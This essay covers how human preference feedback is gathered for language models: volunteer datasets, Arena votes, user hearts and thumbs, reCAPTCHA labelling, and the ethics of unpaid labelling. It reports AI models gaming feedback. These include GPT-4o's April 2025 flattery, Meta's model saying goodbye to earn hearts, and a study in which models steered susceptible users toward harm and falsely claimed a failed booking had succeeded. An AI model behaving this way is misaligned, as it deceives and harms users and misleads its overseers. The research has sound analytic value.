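Volunteers on a training-data project at least know that they are labelling. OpenAssistant aimed to give independent researchers the kind of data that companies keep to themselves. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 153,000 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings.

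The site split the work into small tasks, so little was lost when a volunteer left. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the user or as the assistant, rate a message, or rank several assistant replies to the same message. The project merged volunteers' rankings into one order, and any two replies in that order can be used as a comparison.

Quality control relied mostly on other volunteers. Contributors earned leaderboard points, many of which they received only after others had ranked their replies highly and not marked them as spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the people with the most reports and downvotes. In a sample of about 75,000 messages, the process removed 4.6%, and an automatic classifier rated the removed messages as more toxic on average than the rest. Because the points reward whatever other volunteers like, this system is better at catching vandalism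 than mistakes that are popular with volunteers.

Volunteers also choose the tasks they enjoy. Writing prompts was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got past the opening prompt and only 10,968 were complete.

The resulting models were decent for their time, but the preference data was less useful than the demonstrations. The RLHF version of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model beat the version trained only on demonstrations in a chatbot rating (1068 against 979), tied with it on another test and did worse at coding. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a language model. That seems likely, but this mismatch is a fault in the project's design and is little evidence of how well volunteers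 judge.

The makeup of the volunteer group is harder to fix. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. Although the invitation was open and went out in 35 languages, the group varied less in age and sex than most developers would choose. A small number of enthusiasts also contributed a large part of the data.

### Votes on Arena

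Arena gives visitors free access to leading models in return for their votes. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Developers can use the votes as comparisons, but Arena mainly uses them to rank models, with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

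To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each battle checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83% of the time and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues say these results validate the quality of the votes.

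The figures are less reassuring after a correction for chance. Because GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model, everyone mostly picked it, and two people who did so without reading anything would often have agreed. Each judge's overall preference for GPT-4-Turbo gives the expected rate, leaving ties aside:

| Opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 74.6% |
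| Llama 2 13B | Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and first expert | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and second expert | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

Voters agreed with an expert clearly more often than chance in only one of the four cases. Voters and experts did all put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead, so the test supports using votes to decide which model is better overall. But it is weak evidence that a single vote identifies the better answer, and reward models have to learn from single votes. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

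Votes with many errors can still train a usable reward model. In the label-flipping test by Shen and colleagues, the reward models trained on Arena votes kept 92 to 95% of their peak accuracy at 30% noise. As with HH-RLHF, though, the models' confidence fell unusually fast as noise increased, a hint that many of the votes were already wrong.

The voters are also unusual. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) add in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that they lean towards developers. They point to a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none mentioning Chaucer. About a fifth of the site's prompts from late 2024 to April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates.

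### The dispute over the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that some companies could test many unreleased models on Arena in private and then publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 27 equally good models each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was.

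Singh and colleagues also found that the votes and prompts went mostly to large companies, because their models appeared in more battles. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a similar Llama model, and the version with 70% of its training mix from Arena won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

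Arena replied that any developer may test unreleased models, under a policy that has been public since March 2024, and that new votes soon cancel out the effect of luck. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so improving on it isn't the same as improving on Arena. But it agreed to mark which models it had retired. It also agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

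Arena is right about ArenaHard, and right that luck fades with new votes. But the programmer Simon Willison complained that its first responses skipped the most interesting point, that developers could keep their other scores private. New votes also can't correct for the voters' taste. If one of the 27 versions wins because Arena's voters like its jokes and formatting, it will keep winning. A company that chooses its model this way has optimised for the taste of the site's visitors, even if it never trains on their votes. Singh and several colleagues worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect this argument.

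In their training experiment, Singh and colleagues used the Arena data as demonstrations, so the gain shows how useful it is to know what people on the site ask. The experiment doesn't measure how useful their votes are as preference labels.

### Rising standards

Voters also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

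The most natural explanation for the rise is that better models had raised voters' expectations. A change in who votes doesn't explain it, because the rise also appeared in repeated votes from the same network address. It also didn't depend on the prompts' language or difficulty tags, but the data included no text, so what people asked could have changed in subtler ways.

Comparisons held steady in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner. But in ratings of single answers, a thumbs-down from 2024 may describe an answer that the same person would have accepted in 2023, and a reward model trained on both years together could learn to score newer answers too low. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in circulation to measure the drift. Subtracting the drift in other models' battles cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

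### Hearts at Meta

Chat products mostly collect ratings of single answers, since showing two answers every time would annoy users. Anthropic, which may train on chats that users rate, doesn't say how much weight it gives the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, gives the most detailed account of training on such feedback.

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of answers get one. Meta chose hearts over thumbs because people who gave more hearts were a little more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. This doesn't show that earning hearts brings users back, because people who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return.

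The team collected a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict whether an answer would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts from users.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and varied the weight of the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

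| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The 9.7% figure is barely distinguishable from no change, since its margin of error runs from under 1% to almost 19%.

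Users often give a heart as they leave, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

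Self-selection would produce this pattern, because people rarely give a heart to a correct formula, even when they are grateful for it. The prediction model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it also gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering the data hardly helped with the refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

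Han and colleagues report up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their figures don't show that the version with the 28% gain maintained both. The lower weight on predicted hearts looks like a tolerable trade if one values the friendlier tone. They also propose counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This makes more sense than adding the two scores, because a pleasant goodbye then can't make up for a useless answer.

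### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

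OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with them over the testers and released it.

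That trial was not an independent check on the update, and only the testers applied a different standard from the one used in training. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that flatters more will do well in both training and the trial.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery before future releases, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

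Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The incident doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI changed several things at once and never said how much of the flattery came from this feedback. Meta's results suggest that the weight given to the feedback in training matters a great deal. A thumbs-down on a broken answer is better evidence than a thumbs-up on a pleasant one, so a developer could reasonably keep thumbs-down data while distrusting thumbs-up data.

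### Models that treat susceptible users differently

OpenAI caught the GPT-4o update's flattery within days because it was obvious to everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a failure that would be much harder to spot. They trained Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They used KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers.

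In one setting, simulated users treated the model as a therapist and discussed a temptation such as taking drugs. Some rewarded encouragement to give in and others rewarded sound advice, and a short description of each user included hints about whether they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

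A model that encouraged everybody would lose approval from 98% of users. If it can tell the two groups apart, it gains approval from the 2% and loses none elsewhere, so training always favours treating them differently. This is why 2% is enough. Ordinary labellers are less exposed to this because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

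In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model began to talk users out of the trip, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

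Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the damage, because they average over typical prompts, which would rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently than before training.

No real people took part in these experiments. The descriptions made susceptible users easier to identify than usual, although Williams and colleagues report that the effect remained when the text didn't call them gullible. They also concede that the setting in which users took harmful advice and then rated the model highly was unrealistic. The experiments show that training will lead a model to exploit such users if they exist and the model can recognise them. Nobody has measured how many real users give feedback like this, but the most susceptible 2% of a product's 500 million users would be ten million people.

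### Reading the follow-up message

Most users never press a feedback button, but nearly all of them respond in some other way. Han and colleagues list signals a developer could use, including the mood of the user's next message, whether the conversation continues, and whether the user comes back the following day. A language model could read each follow-up and label the previous answer, counting "perfect, thanks" as approval and "no, I meant the other file" as a complaint. This would cover many more people than hearts do, and users who complain often say what was wrong.

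The labels would be hard to interpret, though. A user who stops writing may have got what they needed or given up. A user who keeps writing may be fascinated or may be trying the same request for the fifth time. The user with the imaginary ticket would also have said thank you, because they wouldn't have discovered the problem until they got to the airport.

Turning a correction into a comparison is also awkward. The Bradley-Terry model compares answers to the same prompt, but the answers before and after a complaint respond to different prompts, because the second prompt includes the complaint. A developer therefore can't just label the first answer as rejected and the second as chosen. They would have to generate a new answer to the original message and get another judgement on whether it is better than the first.

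Measuring users' later behaviour avoids some of these problems but creates others. A user may return the next day because of one excellent answer, out of habit, or because they have an exam coming up. Han and colleagues caution that signals that are very long-term or don't depend on a particular answer are much harder to model. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction is sensible, but this makes it difficult to keep.

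### Finding the users who read both answers

Side-by-side choices avoid several of these difficulties. The user compares two answers to the same prompt, so rising expectations affect both equally. The main worry is that people who want to get on with their work will choose carelessly, and a company can't insert test questions into a user's own conversation to detect this.

Cai and Li propose to detect careless users by taking the two answers from models of unequal quality. Suppose that attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer a share $\mu$ of the time. If $\eta$ is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care, that user picks the stronger model with probability

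$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times out of 50, and a user who clicks at random picks it about 25 times. The company doesn't need to know which answer was better in any single case, and nobody has to label the same pair twice.

A fully attentive user when $\mu$ is 0.6 produces the same 60% rate as a user with attentiveness 0.2 when $\mu$ is 1. The company therefore has to estimate $\mu$ separately, which Cai and Li think would take experts a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's then estimates how attentive each user probably is, and the company drops the least attentive users and trains on feedback from the rest.

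Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model stood in for careful judgement, and each user followed it or clicked at random, depending on their attentiveness. The researchers tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the choices, using DPO, and compared it with the untuned model. One of the two answers always came from Qwen 7B:

| Source of the other answer | $\mu$ | Win rate, all users | After filtering | Filtering with true attentiveness |
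|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering achieved more than half of the gain possible with perfect knowledge of the users when the models were unequal, but had no effect when they were equal, as the formula implies. In tests on two sets of prompts, the gain from filtering ranged from one to six percentage points.

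The simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, so these results are close to a best case. Real users also click less than the simulated ones, and Arena's voters had cast an average of only 2.7 votes each by January 2024. With $\mu$ at 0.74, a careful user who votes three times has a 41% chance of picking the stronger model every time, and a random clicker has a 12.5% chance, so the company would learn very little about either. A product with regular users could do better, but it would have to keep showing them answers from a weaker model, and some would notice.

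The method also assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone. Someone who asks easy questions, which both models answer well, will split their votes evenly no matter how carefully they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts to reduce this problem.

Differences in taste are harder to deal with because the method, like RE-PO, can score unusual taste as poor judgement. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's plainer style would rank near the bottom. If the stronger model also flattered more, the users who liked the flattery would count as the most attentive.

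## Whether captchas could collect preference labels

A captcha is a short test that websites use to tell people from automated programs, such as typing a distorted word or picking out the photos that show a bus. Chatbot users and Arena's voters have at least some interest in the answers they judge, whereas people solve captchas only to get past them. Yet captchas have produced enormous numbers of very accurate labels, so they are a tempting model for collecting free preference labels.

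### A known word and an unknown one

In 2008, people typed more than 100 million captchas a day, by the estimate of von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues in *reCAPTCHA* (2008). The researchers built a service, also called reCAPTCHA, that used this effort to digitise old books and newspapers:

1. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or the word isn't in an English dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious.
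2. A visitor sees the suspicious word beside a control word, whose spelling the system already knows, and has to type both. The order is random.
3. If the visitor gets the control word right, the system lets them through and counts their other answer as a vote.
4. A human vote counts as one and each program's reading as a half. A spelling wins when it reaches 2.5 votes, so two people who agree with each other and with one program are enough.
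5. If the first three people agree with each other but with neither program, the word becomes a control word for later visitors.

On 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, this method got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary text-recognition program. It made 216 errors, and the professional transcription used to check it originally contained 189. In the service's first year, people solved 1.2 billion captchas and deciphered 440 million words.

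The method works because visitors can't tell which word is the test, so they have to try equally hard at both. Agreement between visitors is also strong evidence that they read the word correctly, since a word can be misspelt in so many ways that two people rarely make the same mistake.

The paper's figures imply that visitors spent about 40,000 hours a day on reCAPTCHA work that pairs of professional typists could have done in about 9,000. But visitors would have spent about as long on a conventional captcha anyway. In a test, people took 13.1 seconds on average to solve a reCAPTCHA and 13.5 to solve a conventional one.

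### From old books to street photos

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and began adding photos of house numbers from Street View to it in 2012. SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm* reports that the answers helped Google Maps match the photos to addresses. By 2014, Google had an algorithm that could read reCAPTCHA's distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *New Computer Vision Project Can Solve reCAPTCHAs With Over 99% Accuracy* (2014). In a blog post quoted in IBTimes' *New Google Street View Technology Can Decode CAPTCHA Security Tests*, reCAPTCHA's product manager, Vinay Shet, concluded that typing the answer to a distorted image shouldn't be the only way to tell people from machines.

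Later that year, Google introduced a second version, which analyses the visitor's behaviour and usually asks them only to tick a box. Visitors who look suspicious get an image puzzle. The third version, from 2018, scores visitors in the background and lets each website decide how to use the score.

It is less clear what happened to the answers to the image puzzles. *Creation of Value* reproduces Google's description of the service, which mentions digitising text, annotating images and building machine learning datasets, and names one product, Google Maps.

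Many people believe the puzzles also trained the self-driving cars of Waymo, Google's sister company. The journalist Mark Healy found outside engineers who thought the theory made sense, but Waymo declined to confirm it. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied it and said the data only improved Google Maps. Only the use in Maps is well documented, so the Waymo theory remains a plausible guess.

### The 819 million hours

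The best-known estimate of this unpaid effort comes from *Dazed & Confused* by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023). For 13 months, they put reCAPTCHA v2 on the pages where people at the University of California, Irvine, created computing accounts or recovered passwords. About 3,600 people, nearly all students, completed 9,141 challenges without knowing they were in a study.

The average time was 3.53 seconds. The researchers didn't record who had received an image puzzle, but Google's dashboard showed that about 80% of sessions had needed only the checkbox. So they assumed the fastest 80% of sessions were checkbox-only, which gives averages of 1.85 seconds for a checkbox alone and 10.3 seconds for a checkbox and an image puzzle.

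They then estimated the worldwide total by simple multiplication:

| Version | Seconds per captcha | Captchas per day | Years in use | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (distorted text) | 9.8 | 100 million | 5 | 497 million |
| Second (checkbox and images) | 3.53 | 100 million | 9 | 322 million |

The sum is 819 million hours. At $7.50 an hour, which they give as the US federal minimum wage, that comes to $6.1 billion. (The minimum wage is actually $7.25, which would make it $5.9 billion.)

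The estimate depends almost entirely on the figure of 100 million a day, which comes from a 2010 information page about reCAPTCHA. Searles and colleagues describe it in one place as a number of users and in another as a number of captchas. They assume it stayed constant for 14 years and regard it as conservative, which it may well be. Google's legal team refused their request for large-scale data. In the peer-reviewed version, *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (2025), they kept the estimate but conceded that a trained economist would probably find their analysis amateurish.

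Even if the study's estimate of hours is right, many of those hours produced no labels, because by its averages people spent about 135 million of the second version's 322 million hours ticking boxes. Searles and colleagues also value the labels at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion per sale by treating each of about 250 billion text and image challenges as one saleable label. But in its first year reCAPTCHA needed 2.7 captchas for every word it deciphered, and a puzzle to which Google already knew the full answer would produce no new label.

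The researchers conclude that reCAPTCHA offers practically no security and suggest that its real purpose is to collect free labels and tracking data. Google sells it as a security product, now part of a service called Fraud Defense. Google Cloud states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that since April 2, 2026 it has handled websites' data only on their behalf, and only to run the service and keep its defences effective. If that covers visitors' answers to puzzles, Google can no longer use them to improve its maps.

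### Two answers instead of two words

Suppose a captcha had people choose the better of the two explanations of why the sky is blue. At 240 words a minute, reading two 200-word answers would take 100 seconds, about ten times as long as solving an image puzzle. In the time an image puzzle takes, people could read about 40 words, enough for two 20-word answers and no prompt.

Guessing is also much easier with preference comparisons than with words. Von Ahn and colleagues cite a convention that a program should pass a captcha no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Their system had more than 100,000 control words, so a random guess would almost never succeed. A guess between two answers succeeds half the time, so meeting the same standard would require a visitor to get 14 comparisons in a row right. That would take 23 minutes of reading, and an honest person who gets 90% of comparisons right would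 pass only 23% of the time.

The voting rule also fails. Five votes between two options always give one option at least three, so a rule that requires 2.5 votes would settle every comparison even if everyone clicked at random.

The worst problem is that control questions could have the wrong answer marked as correct. If 70% of people wrongly prefer the answer about the sea, there is a 34% chance that the first three visitors all choose it. Under reCAPTCHA's rule, that comparison would then become a control question, and the site would turn away people who know the physics. On a matter of taste, it would turn away anyone with a minority preference. Visitors would soon learn to pick whatever they thought most people would pick, so the labels would measure guesses about popular opinion rather than visitors' own judgement.

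A developer could avoid this by using only comparisons with an obvious answer as controls, such as one where the worse reply is about a different subject, but a language model can easily answer those. The comparisons that are hard for a model tend to be ones people disagree on, so they have no clearly right answer and are useless as a test. Old print didn't pose this dilemma in 2008 because people could easily read many words that machines couldn't.

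### Could volume make up for carelessness?

A website could leave security to background scoring and require visitors to answer one comparison before they continue. Visitors couldn't fail, so they wouldn't have to conform, but they would also have no reason to read the answers they were comparing.

Captchas might still work if the careless visitors clicked at random. Suppose that 5% of visitors read both answers and choose the better one 80% of the time, while the rest choose at random. The labels would then be right 51.5% of the time, and it would take 400 of them to equal one label from a careful reader. At 100 million captchas a day, that would be equivalent to 250,000 careful labels.

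But people in a hurry click on whatever catches their eye rather than choosing at random. If the other 95% choose the longer answer 60% of the time, a shorter answer gets only 42% of the votes even when it is better. Collecting more votes can't fix this, because the voters share the same bias. The developer could randomise the answers' positions and adjust for length, but could adjust for other shortcuts only by knowing about them.

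Some visitors would also be machines. Searles and colleagues cite a program from 2020 that solved reCAPTCHA's image puzzles with 85% accuracy in 17.5 seconds, and an earlier attack that passed the checkbox every time. sheets.works' *I'm not a robot*, an interactive history of captchas, lists a 100% success rate for an image-recognition model in September 2024. The developer would get some AI-generated labels without knowing which ones they were, as happens when paid labellers consult a chatbot.

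Deliberate manipulation would be easier as well. In the original reCAPTCHA, someone relying on guesswork had to guess three different control words to turn a false reading into a control word, and von Ahn and colleagues put the odds of that at one in 10<sup>15</sup>. With three two-option controls, the odds would be one in eight. A company that wanted a model to recommend its products could feasibly try to manipulate the labels.

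### Labelling businesses and their limits

Selling labels from captchas is an established business. hCaptcha, a rival of reCAPTCHA, offers in *Cost-effective data labeling at scale* to handle millions of tasks a day for companies that train AI. Customers can have people draw boxes around objects, mark points in an image or sort items into categories. To check the work, customers can supply known answers, or hCaptcha can build a set of them as responses come in, much as reCAPTCHA did with its control words.

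The list also includes "Comparison and Detection", but hCaptcha describes this as detection and classification and doesn't mention preferences or language models. The platform behind its labelling can take on any task "that can be evaluated by a computer", according to HUMAN Protocol's *Computer Vision at Human*. Judging whether an answer is too cold for a grieving user doesn't meet that description. In a post about complex annotation, HUMAN Protocol hopes that people will move on to harder kinds of feedback as machines take over the simple ones, but it doesn't describe a captcha that collects the harder kinds.

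There seems to be no documented case of captchas being used to collect preferences between a language model's answers. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since companies disclose little about where their preference data comes from.

The closest existing services collect feedback from people who have agreed to give it. Rapidata's *RLHF* advertises preference judgements for RLHF and DPO within seconds, from what the company calls a network of expert annotators. Google has a volunteer app whose short tasks include "Image Compare" and "Response Rating".

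### Judgements short enough to fit

Choosing between two pictures is the most promising preference task for a captcha, because people can see both at once and decide in a few seconds. Judging at a glance also does less harm with an illustration than with an explanation of light scattering, since people may only glance at the illustration in normal use. The developer could mix in pairs where one picture is visibly corrupted, and discard the votes of visitors who choose the corrupted one but still let them through. This would catch people who aren't looking without penalizing unusual taste. It wouldn't catch faults that people only notice on a second look, such as a hand with six fingers.

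Questions with a right answer suit the old method better. A captcha could show nine generated pictures and ask visitors to mark those with a red cup to the left of a plate. There are 512 possible responses, so agreement between a few people would again be evidence that they had answered correctly, and the labels would help train an image generator to follow instructions. But the labels would be about accuracy rather than preference, and a good vision model could probably supply them too.

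Short texts might work the same way. Visitors could say which of two headlines is clearer, or whether a one-sentence reply is in the language of the question. Labels from either task would do little to help a model write good long answers, where developers most need human judgement.

Even these tasks would take most visitors extra time. In the Irvine study, four out of five sessions needed only a tick in a box, and background scoring doesn't require even that. reCAPTCHA's words added no extra time in 2008, because visitors typed a pair of words instead of another string of letters.

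## The ethics of free and underpaid feedback

A captcha that collected labels would take them from people who only want to reach a web page. Critics call this exploitation, and the same charge can be made against other unpaid feedback. It rests on four premises:

1. Giving feedback is work.
2. The work creates value for a company.
3. The person didn't knowingly agree to do it, or couldn't refuse.
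4. The person gets nothing fair in return.

### Four people who label for free

The premises fit some kinds of feedback much better than others:

| Case | Is it work? | Does a company gain? | Did the person agree knowingly and freely? | What does the person get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captcha before a job application | Yes, for a few seconds | Yes, if it keeps the answers | No | Access to the form |
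| Chatbot asking which answer is better | Yes, for up to a minute or so | Yes | Sometimes | A chatbot, which they may already pay for |
| Vote on Arena | Perhaps, though it can be fun | Yes | Largely | Free use of leading models |
| Volunteering for an open dataset | Yes, often for hours | Any company can use the data | Yes | The dataset, and a part in a project they support |

The objection to unpaid feedback depends much more on consent than on effort. Volunteers have the weakest complaint, even though they do the most work. OpenAssistant's contributors wrote whole conversations, but they knew what the project was for and could stop at any time. A job applicant who has to give feedback spends only a few seconds on it, but can't refuse without giving up the application.

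The chatbot user falls in between. Reading a second answer of 200 words takes about 50 seconds, and someone who wanted only one answer may not realise that the company will train on their choice. But if they can skip the question, they lose nothing by refusing. Employees may have less freedom. In interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), some creative workers said they couldn't really stop their employer from using their work to train AI. Someone whose employer requires them to use a chatbot is in a similar position, although these workers weren't talking about ratings.

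Arena's voters know that their votes produce a public ranking, but they may not know how else Arena uses them. Arena also collects votes on unreleased models and shares the results privately with the developers. According to Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure*, a company profile for investors, Arena has used more than five million votes to train a commercial product that routes requests between models. Someone willing to help with the ranking could still object to working for free on the product.

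### Four replies

Giving free feedback can take very little effort. Three seconds of work at the US federal minimum wage is worth 0.6 cents, which is less than it would cost to send the payment. If a million people each give three seconds, though, the company gets 833 hours of work. The small effort limits what the company owes each person, but it isn't a reason for the company to keep quiet about what it is doing.

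A second defence is that the service is free. This works well for Arena, whose voters get models that would otherwise cost money. It works less well for chatbots, because Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* applies the same feedback rules to free users and to Pro and Max subscribers. With captchas, the person may be paying a different company. Ticketmaster used reCAPTCHA, so a customer buying a concert ticket could also have to transcribe a word for Google.

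Users also gain when models improve, but users who never rate anything gain just as much, so the improvement can't be compensation for rating. It is still a good reason to give feedback when asked. Sometimes, though, a model gets worse, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

Finally, payment might reduce goodwill. If OpenAssistant had paid ten cents for each of its 461,292 quality ratings, the average volunteer would have received about $3.40. People who had enjoyed helping might have started to see the task as a badly paid job. This worry seems reasonable for volunteers, but it doesn't justify leaving captcha solvers unpaid, because they aren't acting out of goodwill.

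### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

An American court has considered a version of the exploitation argument. In January 2015, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts sued Google over a reCAPTCHA that had required her to type two words to open a Gmail account the previous August. She claimed that only one word served a security purpose, and that Google, without telling her, used the other to get free transcription for Google Books, Google Maps and paying clients such as the *New York Times*. She wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had solved a reCAPTCHA to use a Google service, and a separate group of Massachusetts residents.

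Gmail's terms of service required disputes to go to court in California under California law, so a Massachusetts judge transferred the case there. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2016), in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, dismissed it that February and didn't allow the plaintiff to amend her claims. The ruling gave several reasons:

- **Concealment:** A company has to disclose a fact only if a reasonable consumer would think it important. Rojas-Lozano never claimed that she would have given up the account if she had known about the second word. Her lawyer told the court he hadn't asked her.
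- **Loss:** Google's profit wasn't her loss, and a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect payment for a few seconds of typing.
- **Wages:** She wasn't Google's employee, and she cited no California law that entitles anyone else to pay for typing a word.
- **Fairness:** Any harm from typing one word didn't outweigh the benefits, which included a free email account and better versions of Google Maps and Google Books.

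The ruling shows how hard it is to challenge this practice under consumer law, but it doesn't show that the practice is fair. Corley asked whether disclosure would have changed what the plaintiff did. That test best protects companies whose services are hardest to do without. Hardly anyone would give up an email account to avoid typing one word, which is what critics mean when they say that people can't refuse.

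A court might rule differently on a longer task, such as comparing two long answers, because work that takes more than a few seconds is harder to dismiss as trivial. But according to a footnote in the ruling, some courts have refused even employees pay for periods of up to about ten minutes a day. A new statute would probably help labellers more than a longer task would, because no existing one covers the value of a transcribed word. A California statute did recognise the commercial value of a person's endorsement, which is partly why Corley distinguished an earlier case in which Facebook users could sue over the use of their names and "likes" in advertisements.

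### Data as labour

Some economists and technologists want the law to treat people who supply data more like workers. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that treating data as free ignores the part users play in creating it, weakens their incentive to create good data and distributes the gains unequally. In a Brookings Institution summary of the same name, Lanier and Weyl describe the big platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can keep the price of data low. They propose unions of data suppliers that could bargain over payment, call strikes and certify the quality of the data. They also suggest that regulators consider a "minimum data wage".

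The philosopher Jonker (2024) argues in *Is Data Labor?* that whether supplying data counts as labour depends on why one is asking. In everyday life, calling something work means that it is important and takes effort, so it has a claim on our time. Jonker imagines two people playing the same video game when their families call them to dinner. One is relaxing after a day at the office, and the other is a professional practising a manoeuvre. Only the professional can say they are working. By this standard, paid feedback for RLHF is labour, while most of the data people generate online is not.

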